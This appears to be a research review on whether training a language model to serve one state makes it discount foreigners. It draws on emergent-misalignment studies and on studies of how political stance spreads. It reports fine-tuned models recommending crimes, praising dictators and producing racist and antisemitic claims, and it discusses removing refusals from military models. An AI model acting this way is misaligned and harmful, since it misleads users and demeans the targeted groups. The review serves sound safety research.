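# Whether training a model to serve one nation generalizes to disregard for foreigners

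## What does it mean to train a model to serve one nation?

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google supply these models to the public as assistants, and also to armed forces and intelligence services. Some of the government versions seem to differ from the public ones mainly in where they run, but others have had extra training. Training a model to work for one state might also make it give less weight to harm done to foreigners, slant its factual claims, or turn hostile in tasks unrelated to states. Nobody seems to have tested this directly, so most of the evidence is indirect.

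The US military already uses AI models widely. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*, reports that 1.7 million of the roughly 3 million people in the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) use GenAI.mil, the department's own AI platform. Much of this use is probably paperwork, since a person familiar with OpenAI's side told him that most military work is unclassified, routine work in personnel, logistics and contracting. But the models have also moved closer to combat. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on AI in national security mentions May 2026 agreements with eight companies to put their systems on classified networks. Salvaggio's opinion essay *America's First War in Age of LLMs Exposes Myth of AI Alignment* (2026) cites a newspaper report that US officials asked Anthropic's Claude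 for targeting advice during the war in Iran.

### How a model comes to work for someone

Developers train an assistant in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict a very large body of text. The resulting base model can continue almost any text in almost any voice, but it has no fixed role. Post-training is all later training that shapes how the model answers.

One common form of post-training is fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Each example is usually a question paired with the answer the developer wants. The training software adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to make that answer slightly more likely, and repeats this over thousands or millions of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a person or a program scores them, and the software adjusts the weights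 to make high-scoring answers more likely. Scale AI, a US contractor, used both methods to turn Meta's Llama 3 into a military model called Defense Llama. According to DefenseScoop (2024), the team relied on human ratings to get the tone right.

The model uses the same weights for everything it does, so training that improves an answer about artillery can also change the weights behind an answer about school meals. Researchers use the term generalization when a lesson from training carries over to cases outside the training data.

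A model's principal is the person or body whose instructions and interests it is meant to serve. *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, names three: Anthropic, the businesses that build products on Claude, and the users. Under this scheme, a defence ministry can become a principal without any training, by being the customer that writes the instructions, but the arrangement ends when those instructions are removed. If a developer instead trains the model to treat a state as its principal, the preference is stored in the weights and can affect the model's behaviour whoever is using it.

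Many military-branded AI products may involve no retraining. When the Department of War announced GenAI.mil, it described Google's Gemini for Government as a system that looks up documents and searches the web before it answers. In a later release on ChatGPT Mil, it promised a product "tailored to warfighter needs", but the features it listed were chat, files and projects in a secure environment. None of those features requires a change to the model's weights. If the products have no other customization, most of the worry about side effects of training does not apply to them.

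### Four kinds of adaptation

When developers do retrain a model for military work, they may be doing any of four things, which public debate tends to confuse. An example with two invented states helps distinguish them. Norland's army is buying the model, and Sudria is Norland's rival.

The simplest form of this training is teaching military knowledge. An invented training example is a question about what load a Norland army pontoon bridge can bear, with an answer that gives the figure and the manual it comes from. EdgeRunner AI, a US company, has published its method for this. FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues (2025), in *EdgeRunner 20B*, started from gpt-oss-20b, a publicly released OpenAI model. They had one language model summarize each military document, a second write questions and answers from the summary, and a third accept, repair or discard the results. They trained on 1.6 million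 of these records and describe their objective as "knowledge injection".

The trained model performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5 on the company's military tests. Across four tests at three reasoning settings, it won three comparisons, lost two and tied seven. On six general tests covering science, mathematics, instruction-following and popular misconceptions, it did significantly worse than its parent model in only one of eighteen comparisons. This is mildly reassuring about its skills, but none of these tests measures how it treats foreigners. The company also keeps its military tests secret and offers audits only to US military members and civil servants.

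Military knowledge can include the duties of soldiers. Scale AI's *Defense Llama* (2024) lists international humanitarian law among the model's training material, alongside doctrine and Pentagon policy.

Removing refusals is a separate task from teaching military knowledge. Ordinary assistants often decline questions about weapons and violence. Suppose a Norland sergeant asks how insurgents hide roadside bombs, so that his patrol can spot them. The ordinary assistant declines, and the training example supplies a useful answer instead. Military users have reason to want this. Tadross, whose team trained Defense Llama, told DefenseScoop that an officer running an exercise will slam the laptop shut if advised to seek a diplomatic solution. FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, found that general models refuse many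 legitimate questions from soldiers. They also found that a model with added military knowledge refused about as often as the model it was built from, so teaching the knowledge can leave the refusals in place.

AI companies give different accounts of how they adapt models for national security work. On its page about Claude Gov, a set of models for US national security customers, Anthropic writes that these models refuse less when handling classified information and went through the same safety testing as its other models. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says the company will not supply models with "guardrails off" and accuses other laboratories, without naming them, of having reduced theirs. "Refusal" can mean declining to summarize a secret memo or declining to help plan the shelling of a village, and training a model out of the first need not affect the second.

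In its January strategy memorandum, the Department of War (2026) calls for models free of usage policies that restrict lawful military applications, and for contracts that permit "any lawful use", language that Defense One (2026) also quotes. A supplier could accept these terms of sale without retraining a model. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, Anthropic's dispute with the department was also over terms of use, because the company wanted a promise that the department would not use its models for autonomous weapons or surveillance. Claude was missing when the department added ChatGPT and Grok to GenAI.mil, although a judge had ruled a week earlier that the department acted unlawfully in designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

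Training a model to treat a state as its principal goes further than either of these. Suppose a user who hasn't mentioned a nationality asks how to divide fishing rights fairly between Norland and Sudria, and the training answer gives the division that suits Norland best. The model is being trained to take Norland's side, even though nothing in the answer is unkind to Sudrians. Fine-tuning a model to favor a state in this way is national-loyalty training, whether or not it names an adversary.

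The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) is the closest thing to an official basis for training a model to serve one nation. It orders agencies to adapt commercial models for national security work and to make sure they are steerable, meaning that a system's internal behaviour can be shaped "to pursue a given set of objectives". It also calls for AI systems that respect the chain of command, and directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable or alter a model without the government's knowledge. Nearly all of this concerns who controls the model. A model can obey American officers without favouring American interests when a stranger asks it about fishing rights. The memorandum never names national loyalty as a training aim, and it forbids embedding ideological bias. Still, "a given set of objectives" is broad enough to cover loyalty, and the memorandum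 provides for a classified annex.

Deep retraining seems less likely because the Department of War wants new models in service within 30 days of their public release, which would leave little time to build a new allegiance into each one and test the result.

That leaves adversary framing, which is training text that presents another state or its people as opponents. For example, a user asks for a summary of Sudria's new container port, and the training answer calls the port the enemy's latest move and its dockworkers agents of the regime. Loyalty to Norland does not require this framing, and a model with no principal could learn it from hostile newspapers.

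Defence suppliers use the word "adversary" freely. Scale AI gives the example of a planner who needs to know how an adversary would attack a US base, and its *Fine-Tuned LLMs for Defense* advertises help with understanding adversary vulnerabilities. These examples describe how a model is used, and are not evidence that anyone trained it to regard foreigners as enemies. A planner has to ask such questions, and a good answer may require the model to reason from the other side's perspective.

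A model could also pick up adversary framing without anyone intending it. The technology news site The Decoder reports that the Pentagon is discussing whether to let companies train military versions of their models on classified data, including surveillance reports and battlefield assessments. Previously, models could read such data but not be trained on it. Intelligence officers write these documents about opponents from their own side's perspective, so a model trained on enough of them might absorb that viewpoint along with the facts, though this is speculation.

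The developers' and defence bodies' pages document training models on specialist knowledge and reducing their refusals. Training a model to treat a state as its principal and deliberately framing others as adversaries remain suppositions. All of these pages are American, so they don't show what other governments do.

### Partiality and disregard

Serving one state is not wrong in itself. A government lawyer is expected to argue only her own state's case, but she may not forge evidence against a foreign claimant or lie to the court. A soldier fights for one side but owes duties to civilians on the other. Partiality means advancing one side's aims, and it does not require disregard, which means ignoring harm to some people.

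Anthropic draws much the same line in its constitution, which separates principals, on whose behalf Claude acts, from people whose interests Claude should still weigh. When Claude negotiates for someone, it should be honest and considerate towards the other party without representing that party's interests. The company says it wrote the document for its general-access models and that some specialized models do not fully fit it, so parts of it may not apply to Claude Gov.

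The published terms of the OpenAI agreement are partial in that they rule out intentional domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals" but don't extend that protection to foreigners abroad. Many states protect their own people from surveillance more than they protect others, and we can't infer what the model has learned from a contract clause.

The law of war imposes some duties to foreigners. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026), a commentary on AI in targeting, names three principles that bind the parties to a conflict: distinction, precaution and proportionality. Distinction, set out in Article 48 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977), requires the parties to distinguish at all times between civilians and combatants and to direct their operations only against military objectives. The United States never ratified the Protocol, but it accepts distinction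 as binding. Precaution requires an attacker to take feasible steps to spare civilians. Proportionality forbids an attack on a military target if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive relative to the military advantage.

The law therefore tolerates some civilian deaths, so helping to plan a lawful strike is not enough to show that a model disregards foreigners. The model would show disregard if it gave the same deaths less weight because the dead were Sudrian.

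Adverse distinction is the legal term for treating protected people worse because of who they are. Article 13 of the Fourth Geneva Convention, from 1949, extends a set of general protections, including those for hospitals and the wounded, to the whole population of the countries in conflict, without adverse distinction based on race, nationality, religion or political opinion. The convention still allows some differences in treatment. For example, a state may intern enemy nationals on its own territory if its security makes this absolutely necessary, but it must treat them humanely. A model that knew the law would reflect both the ban on adverse distinction and the differences the convention allows.

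### The three outcomes in question

Given that distinction, three things could count as harmful side effects, and a model could show one of them without the others.

Lower concern for foreign civilians would show up in pairs of cases that differ only in the nationality of the people at risk. The model is discounting Sudrians if it accepts more deaths among them than among Norlanders for the same military gain, advises less care for them, or fails to mention the harm to them. The comparison also has to include the same model before the training, because the gap may already have existed. Training that made the model equally careless of everyone would be a serious defect, but it would not be disregard for foreigners in particular.

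Slanted factual claims are a matter of honesty. A model deceives no one if a Norland diplomat asks for the strongest case for her country's claim to an island and the model writes it. But when a user asks who fired first, or how many people died, the model should answer according to the evidence. It slants its claims if its answers to such questions shift towards the favoured state after training, or if it leaves out facts that are inconvenient for that state.

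Hostility in unrelated tasks is the strangest of the three, because the tasks give the model no reason to take sides. The model might write worse software for a Sudrian hospital than for a Norland one, or insult a student who mentions she grew up in Sudria. It might also become hostile to users in general, including Norlanders. That would look like emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of harmful examples can start to behave harmfully in many other situations.

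## Why would a narrow lesson change a model's wider behaviour?

In 2025 Betley, Tan and colleagues came across emergent misalignment when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 Python programming tasks. The requests were ordinary, but the answers contained security holes that the users had not asked for. The fine-tuned model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that it praised dictators and recommended crimes. *Nature* published a version of Betley and Tan's study in 2026.

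According to Nadaf, the original team saw misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight questions they had selected, but in 6% on 48 questions they had registered in advance. The lower figure is probably the better guide to how broad the effect was, because the team couldn't have picked those 48 questions for their results.

The team also ran a control that kept the insecure code but had the user request it for a security course. A model fine-tuned on this version showed little of the broad misalignment. The two training sets contained nearly the same code, so learning to write insecure code can't be what made the first model malicious. The difference lies in what the code suggests about its author, who is either malicious or careless if they slip a security hole into a customer's program, but helpful if they write the same program for a teacher.

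Other groups have reproduced the main effect. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports it in GPT-4o trained on insecure code, and then in models trained on wrong advice in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Correct advice in the same fields did not cause it. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained only on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones, which matters for national training data because a ministry's slanted answers would presumably be plausible.

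Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, compared secure with insecure code in four models. They asked each model eight open-ended questions, 30 times each, and GPT-4o scored the answers from 0 to 100, with higher scores for better-aligned answers.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
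| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

The result is clear for the two OpenAI models. The two Qwen models, from Alibaba, lost points after training on secure code as well as insecure code, and their answers became much less coherent in both cases, so general damage probably explains some of their decline. After Qwen3.5 was trained on insecure code, the judge could give a valid score to only 140 of its 240 answers.

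The evidence for the security-course control is weaker than the evidence for the main effect. Nadaf repeated the control on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and did not get the original ordering. Models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2% of the time, and models trained on the security-course version did so 4.5 to 8.0% of the time. The main effect was already weak in this model, so the failed replication may mean little, but an argument that relies on the control should take it into account.

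### The persona account

The most common explanation is that fine-tuning changes which character the model plays. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) sets out this account in detail, using "persona" to mean a character with consistent traits and attitudes that a model can express.

Their account begins with pre-training. To predict text well, a model needs some representation of the people in it and of the person who wrote it. They give the example of a short story in which Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. A good continuation has to reflect that David wants the job and that Linda doesn't know this. From a very large body of text, a model learns to represent many such characters, real and fictional, pleasant and unpleasant.

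Post-training then shapes one character, the Assistant, whose replies to users the model writes. Developers reward helpful and honest answers, and the Assistant comes to resemble a helpful and honest person.

Fine-tuning continues the same process with new evidence. For any training example, Marks and colleagues propose asking, "What sort of character would say y in response to x?" They expect training on that example to make the Assistant more like that character. Someone who adds a security hole that nobody requested is malicious, or perhaps a saboteur or a joker, and such people behave badly in other ways too. That is why the model also behaves badly when asked about money or politics. When the user has explicitly asked for insecure code, supplying it doesn't suggest bad character, so the model's wider behaviour should change little.

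Wang and colleagues suggest that if a model's weights already contain a representation of a malicious speaker, fine-tuning on bad answers can strengthen it. That would make those answers more likely, along with everything else such a speaker would say, without the model having to reflect on its own character.

Wang and colleagues also looked for these representations inside GPT-4o. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. They used a sparse autoencoder to break these activations into simpler components, called features, which people can sometimes interpret. Out of 2.1 million features, they selected the 1,000 or so whose activity had risen most after the harmful fine-tuning. They then tested each one by adding it to the ordinary model's activations, and found the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly.

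The strongest of the ten features was most active in pre-training text on speech by morally questionable characters, and the team named it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to ordinary GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed such answers. Several of the other features concerned sarcasm, so a model that gives terrible advice may partly be imitating satire. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results in four openly available models, where adding a single feature raised misalignment to as much as 62%.

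### Removing and adding the persona

Features found by comparing a misaligned model with its parent could be an effect of the training rather than the cause of the misalignment. Nadaf tried to rule this out by locating the persona representation before any harmful fine-tuning.

He had the Qwen model write a response under a neutral prompt and then read that response back twice, once under a prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once under a prompt that described the speaker as carefully cautious. The words were identical both times, so the difference in activations could only reflect who was supposed to be speaking. He did this in four unrelated domains, including code. In each domain, the differences fell mostly along a few directions in the model's activations, which together make up a subspace. The four subspaces overlapped by 0.51 on a scale where random subspaces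 would overlap by less than 0.001. Most of what they shared was distinct from writing style.

Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on harmful data while deleting this subspace from the activations at every step. None of the model's answers to a broad set of questions were misaligned, compared with 27.7% without the deletion. Deleting a random subspace of the same size instead resulted in a rate of 27.5%.

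The reverse test used the original model, which had received no harmful training. Nadaf added the persona directions to its activations at increasing strength, and the share of misaligned answers rose from 0% to 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and then 45.4%, while the answers stayed coherent. A random direction of the same strength produced no misalignment.

This is good evidence that misalignment spreads in this model only if something that separates reckless speakers from careful ones is available during training. It is weaker evidence for the full persona account, because the deletion also removed the narrow lesson. The model gave the harmful answers it had been trained on about 90% of the time before the deletion and never afterwards. Nadaf points out that he measured both outcomes on the same alignment scale, so an operation that improves all answers will appear to remove the narrow lesson too. Even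 so, he can't separate removing the misalignment from removing the capacity to play a bad character.

The results also all come from one mid-sized model. It had already been through post-training, so the experiment can't show whether the persona structure came from that or from pre-training text. And when Nadaf deleted the subspace from a model that was already misaligned, only about a third of the misalignment went away.

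### Explaining the spread by similarity of data

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that talk of evil personas obscures a simpler explanation. In their view, a model that learns to give harmful answers will give more of them to prompts that resemble its training data than to prompts that don't.

To measure how closely test prompts resembled the training prompts, the researchers ran the training prompts through the model before the harmful fine-tuning and averaged the activations. They did the same for each of 822 test prompts, drawn from real conversations with chatbots, and calculated its distance from the training average. After the fine-tuning, another model scored the answers for harmfulness. Across twelve combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, where −1 would mean that closer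 prompts always got more harmful answers. Before the fine-tuning, the same models showed almost no correlation (−0.07).

The figure of −0.73 somewhat overstates how well distance predicts the answer to any single prompt. Li and colleagues averaged the scores within small bins of prompts, which smooths out noise, and they reported the layer of each model where the correlation was best. The pattern is probably real, since it appears across many layers. But rewording a prompt or adding a few random tokens to the end changed the harmfulness of the answers a good deal, and distance could not predict how.

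Their test of format is more persuasive. They took bad medical advice, which normally comes as a question and an answer, and rewrote it as programming tasks with the same content. They also rewrote insecure code as advice. Training data in code form caused about half as much misalignment on average. This is hard to explain with a simple version of the persona account, because bad medical advice suggests a bad adviser in either format.

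Li and colleagues also compared fine-tuned models with models that had been told to act evil. The fine-tuned models were most harmful near their training data, with an average correlation between distance and harmfulness of −0.75 on this second set of prompts. The models under an evil prompt averaged −0.08, and Li and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment is not a general switch to an evil persona. However, the −0.08 averages four models that behaved very differently. An evil prompt gave a correlation of −0.66 in the Olmo model, almost the same as fine-tuning (−0.65), but +0.69 in the Gemma model. The comparison therefore shows little more than that the two methods often differ.

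The disagreement may be smaller than it looks. Nadaf found that three misaligned models had shifted in almost the same internal direction, but all three had learned from bad advice. Li and colleagues also found similar directions in models trained on advice, with a similarity of 0.77 between medical and financial data in the Olmo model. The similarity between medical advice and insecure code was about zero. When they removed the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice, its misalignment rose from 4.5% to 15.3%. So there is probably no single "bad character" that all harmful data brings out, though there could be several. Wang and colleagues noticed that their insecure-code models tended to talk about control and privacy violations, while the advice models tended to give users harmful advice.

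The similarity account also doesn't obviously explain the security-course control, in which the code barely changes. The different request would change the activations the training prompts produce, which might be enough to explain the difference in behaviour, but Li and colleagues' four main training sets don't include the security-course version. The activations they use to measure distance may also encode what kind of speaker a prompt calls for, in which case the two accounts would partly describe the same thing.

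### What the accounts imply for national loyalty

Applying these accounts to national-loyalty training means extrapolating, since even political fine-tuning, which comes nearer, is not the same thing.

If the persona account is right, the effect of national-loyalty training depends on who would plausibly have written the training answers. The pre-training text includes many people who work for one country, such as treaty lawyers, army medics and propagandists. Answers that argue Norland's case openly and stay within the law would fit a government lawyer, and a model that became more like one would favour Norland without being hostile to Sudrians. Answers that sneer at Sudrians, or mislead a user who wanted a neutral answer, would better fit a propagandist.

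In the second case, all three harmful outcomes could occur together. Someone who despises Sudrians would presumably care less when they die, slant the facts against them, and do sloppy work for their hospitals. The account also implies that openness matters. Suppose one developer writes training prompts in which a Norland official asks for the strongest Norland position, and another attaches the same answers to neutral questions from the public. By analogy with the security-course control, the first model should change less outside the training topic, because the answers in the second set come from someone who secretly takes sides.

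Under the similarity account, the model's behaviour depends more on the topic and format of the question. After training on disputes between Norland and Sudria, the model should behave differently on other questions about the two countries, and perhaps on other territorial disputes. It should change very little when a user wants help with a spreadsheet. Training data written as questions and answers should affect ordinary conversations more than data in a less similar format would. It is hard to predict how the model would respond to a request for hospital software that happens to mention Sudria, because one word may or may not make the prompt similar enough to the training data.

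Both accounts allow for slanted answers about Sudria, and they differ most over hostility in unrelated tasks. The similarity account has another gap. Its evidence comes from models that learned harmful answers, so we can use it to predict where a trained behaviour will appear, but not whether partiality would ever turn into something worse.

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) offer a version of the persona account in which the instructions present during training also matter. Developers often place a fixed instruction, called a system prompt, before every training example. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a model has a default persona, which influences its behaviour under every prompt, and local personas that particular prompts bring out. Training should therefore have wide effects if it changes the default persona, but if it changes a local one, the effects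 should mostly be limited to the prompts that bring that persona out.

They tested this by fine-tuning two small models on four habits, one of which was mentioning goblins in answers to all kinds of questions. They trained each habit separately under 15 different system prompts, which produced 120 fine-tuned models. A habit learned under "You are a helpful assistant" tended to appear under other prompts too, but it tended to stay with its training prompt if that prompt moved the model further from its default persona. Distance from the default correlated with narrower spread at 0.72 in one model and 0.59 in the other.

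This would make the system prompt an important design choice for a developer supplying a model to a state. If every loyalty example begins by describing the model as a planning aide on Norland's general staff, the loyalty might stay largely within that role. If the examples carry only a generic assistant prompt, the loyalty would be more likely to affect how the model helps a student with homework. This is only a reasonable guess, because goblins and national loyalty are quite different.

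### A worked example

The persona account can be turned into simple arithmetic. The numbers here are invented, and so are the characters.

Suppose Norland's government is fine-tuning a model that has only two personas available. One is a lawful public servant, who advances Norland's interests and respects the rights of Sudrians. The other is a contemptuous nationalist, who advances the same interests but thinks Sudrians don't matter. Before training, the public servant has a weight of 95% and the nationalist 5%.

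Each training answer shifts these weights according to how likely each persona was to write it. The likelihood ratio is the probability that the nationalist would have written the answer, divided by the probability that the public servant would have. If the examples are independent and all have the same ratio, Bayes' rule gives:

odds of the nationalist after training = odds before × (likelihood ratio)^(number of examples)

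The odds of the nationalist start at 5 to 95, or about 0.053. Suppose an answer about fishing rights argues for Norland's preferred division and adds that Sudrian crews will complain whatever they get. A public servant might occasionally write that, but the nationalist is a little more likely to. If the nationalist is 1.2 times as likely, 20 such examples multiply the odds by 1.2^20, or about 38. This raises the odds to about 2.0, a 67% probability of the nationalist. Because no single answer was shocking, a reviewer who read them one at a time might have approved them all.

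If the answer instead argues for the same division and stops there, both personas were equally likely to write it, so the ratio is 1.0 and the nationalist stays at 5%, however many examples the government adds. If the answer also recommends giving Sudrian crews time to leave before the new limits take effect, the nationalist is less likely to have written it. At a ratio of 0.8, 20 examples bring the nationalist down to about 0.06%.

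All three training sets favour Norland equally. Both personas in this toy model are loyal, so the outcome depends only on the attitude that comes with their loyalty.

Real datasets would contain a mixture. With ten examples at a ratio of 1.2 and ten at 0.8, the nationalist ends up at about 3.4%, slightly below the starting point. At these ratios, the contemptuous examples must make up more than 55% of the data for the nationalist to gain.

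### Where real training departs from the arithmetic

The assumption that the answers are independent is the least realistic part. Answers written by the same author or language model share habits, so the twentieth adds little evidence to the first nineteen. If 6,000 examples really were independent, a likelihood ratio of just 1.001 per example would raise the nationalist's probability from 5% to about 95%. Almost any large dataset with a faint slant would then transform a model, and the experiments don't show that.

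Wang and colleagues' results from mixing good and bad data only partly match the toy calculation. Misalignment did have a threshold, appearing when about 25% of the health answers were wrong, but for code it took 75%. However, the toxic persona feature was already more active when only 5% of the data was bad, while the model's answers still looked fine. In the toy calculation, data that is 95% good pushes the bad persona down from the start.

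Recovery is also much faster than it would be if training added up evidence. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model that had learned from 6,000 insecure programs and fine-tuned it on correct code. Misalignment almost vanished after 120 examples, so each correct example would have had to count for about 50 insecure ones. Evidently, either later examples matter more than earlier ones or the model was still close to its original Assistant persona.

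Much of what fine-tuning does to a model may have nothing to do with inferring an author. Nadaf measured how far the first training step pushed a model towards misaligned answers. Insecure code pushed it further than the same code written for a security course, as the persona account predicts, but the difference was only about 7% of the push they shared. A step on harmless chat data pushed it slightly further than insecure code did. The source of the shared push is unknown. The content of the training data doesn't fully explain the change in wider behaviour either, since Vetter and colleagues found that human-written documents do not reliably cause it, even when synthetic question-and-answer pairs made from them do.

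The calculation also assumes that the personas stay intact while their weights change, but Costa and Vicente think the personas blur too. They had models answer a questionnaire about moral values while playing 100 different people. After insecure-code training, GPT-4o chose the most extreme ratings 73% of the time, compared with 19% before training and 48% after secure-code training. Its answers for the same person also varied more from one attempt to the next. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) notes that the persona selection model does not predict how coherent the new persona will be. A model that goes wrong under national-loyalty training might therefore be erratic towards both Sudrians and Norlanders, which would be hard to recognize as nationalism.

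Lastly, a persona with a weight of 67% need not produce hostile answers 67% of the time. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, look at the rates of behaviour directly. They fine-tuned five models on unsafe advice in one subject, such as medicine, and compared how often the models gave unsafe answers there with how often they did so in other subjects, such as home repairs. The two rates fell close to a line:

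Φ⁻¹(rate in the other subject) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate in the training subject)

Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve, stretches out differences near 0% and 100%. The constants α and β depend on the pair of subjects. The slope β describes how strongly the behaviour carries over, and roughly the same line fitted models from different developers. Training for longer, or with a different learning rate, mostly moved a model along the line, so a developer who used these settings to reduce the spread would also weaken the lesson. Changing which layers were trained, however, changed the slope for unsafe advice.

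If something similar holds for national loyalty, a developer could fit a line to results from earlier models, then use it to estimate how partial a new model will be on other topics from how partial it is on its training topic. The slope would have to come from experiment because it differs between traits. National loyalty could spread like unsafe advice, which was usually weaker in new subjects than in the training subject, or like sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement), which appeared about as often in both.

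## Does training on one side's views spread to unrelated subjects?

Partisan training is more similar to national-loyalty training than training on insecure code or bad medical advice is, because an answer can take a political side and still be accurate and well meant. Several groups have found that a political lean learned on one subject appears on others, though how far it spreads and whether it keeps the same direction vary widely between experiments.

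Chen, He and colleagues (2024) ran an early experiment on this in *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?* They had GPT-4 write a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer to each of about 6,000 questions on six subjects in American politics: crime and guns, the economy, gender and sexuality, immigration, race, and science. They then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 on about 1,000 of one side's answers on a single subject, after removing any question that touched on the other five.

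GPT-4 labelled each answer from the fine-tuned models as left (−1), neutral (0) or right (1), and the bias score is the average of these labels. Both models moved in the trained direction on most of the subjects they had not been trained on, and some of the rightward changes came close to 2, the largest possible. For example, GPT-3.5 leaned strongly right on science after training on right-leaning answers about race.

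Training on only 100 examples about gender also moved Llama-2 in the trained direction on the economy and race. On immigration, 100 left-leaning examples about gender moved the model from roughly neutral to about −0.7, but 100 right-leaning ones made almost no difference. The model still shifted substantially when the researchers mixed 1,000 partisan examples into 52,000 general-purpose ones.

These scores probably overstate what an ordinary user would see. Chen and colleagues' prompt template asks the model to reflect a distinct political ideology, so the scores mostly show which side a model picks when asked to pick one. However, the models also moved in the same directions on a standard political questionnaire with its own scoring method, so GPT-4's labelling alone doesn't explain the result.

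In *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause of this spread inside four small Llama and Qwen models. They trained a left-leaning and a right-leaning version of each model on each of the six subjects, and recorded which neurons (the model's computing units) differed most between the two versions. About 4.35% of neurons differed strongly on all six subjects. When they copied the activity of these neurons from a right-leaning model into the original model, the original model's answers moved right on every subject. Copying the activity of neurons tied to one subject mostly affected answers on that subject.

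These models seem to have something like a general political lean, which training on any one subject can change. This can't fully explain the spread, because freezing the general neurons during fine-tuning reduced it by only about 20% on average.

### Milder data

GPT-4 had written those training answers to convey a partisan viewpoint. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, asked whether data that most reviewers would approve could have the same effect.

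The researchers' main datasets use 200 questions about economics, each with a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced answer in dry academic prose. For example, when the question is about the best tax base, the right-leaning answer favours taxing consumption at low rates, the left-leaning one favours taxing capital and wealth, and the balanced one weighs efficiency against fairness. They checked by keyword search and by hand that the answers stayed on economics.

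They built several other datasets in the same way. One has 100 questions about music, answered either by a conservative, working-class American who likes country or by a progressive who prefers hip-hop, pop and indie. Another has 50 workplace questions, answered as a diversity-minded human resources consultant might answer them. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 separately on each dataset and tested the resulting models on subjects that weren't in the data.

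A language model judged each answer on a scale from 0 (right) to 1 (left). The shift score compares the same questions before and after training:

shift = average score after fine-tuning − average score before fine-tuning

A negative shift is a move to the right. On 25 economics questions kept out of the training data, the original GPT-4.1 averaged 0.54 and the model trained on right-leaning economics averaged 0.31, a shift of −0.23.

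That case only shows that the model learned what it was trained on. Graham and colleagues use "breadth" to mean the range of other subjects on which the shift is clearly different from zero. The table shows six of their ten subjects, and its last column gives the result for right-leaning answers rewritten in ChatGPT's friendly style.

| Subject | Right-leaning economics | Left-leaning economics | Balanced economics | Right-leaning, ChatGPT style |
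|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal justice | −0.32 | +0.20 | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Environment | −0.25 | +0.17 | −0.10 | −0.24 |
| Non-Western politics | −0.23 | +0.20 | −0.04 | −0.11 |
| Education | −0.21 | +0.19 | −0.06 | −0.22 |
| Health and medicine | −0.17 | +0.23 | −0.05 | −0.08 |
| Cultural taste | −0.13 | +0.20 | −0.02 | −0.06 |

The right-leaning and left-leaning models shifted in the expected directions on all ten subjects. For the right-leaning model, the shift on criminal justice was at least as large as the shift on economics itself. Answers about everyday matters such as holidays and food also shifted, but usually by less.

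Country music had nearly the same effect as economics. The model trained on the country fan's answers moved right by 0.30 on criminal justice and 0.27 on non-Western politics. The 50 workplace answers moved GPT-4.1 left by 0.15 on average, about 90% of the effect of the left-leaning economics data. This matters for government suppliers because buyers of a human resources assistant are unlikely to think of its training as political.

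A language model used to judge political lean may have a lean of its own, so the researchers also used tests without a judge. One test compared GPT-4.1's answers to 1,506 multiple-choice survey questions with those of Americans. The score was the model's similarity to Democrats minus its similarity to Republicans. The original model scored 0.047, the one trained on right-leaning economics 0.008, and the one trained on left-leaning economics 0.072. These shifts are small, but they are in the same directions as those in the judge's ratings.

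### Extreme answers about social groups

The most alarming result came from eight short, neutral prompts of the form "What do you think about [group or topic]?" Each model answered each prompt 20 times, and GPT-4.1 labelled the answers as extreme or not. None of the original model's answers were labelled extreme, compared with 28% for the model trained on right-leaning economics and 51% for the one trained on the country fan's tastes.

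Some of these answers were plainly racist. The economics model generated the claim that group differences in test scores and self-control among Asian people are substantially heritable, and the country-music model repeated an antisemitic claim about Jewish power, with a false figure for Congress. The training data mentioned neither group.

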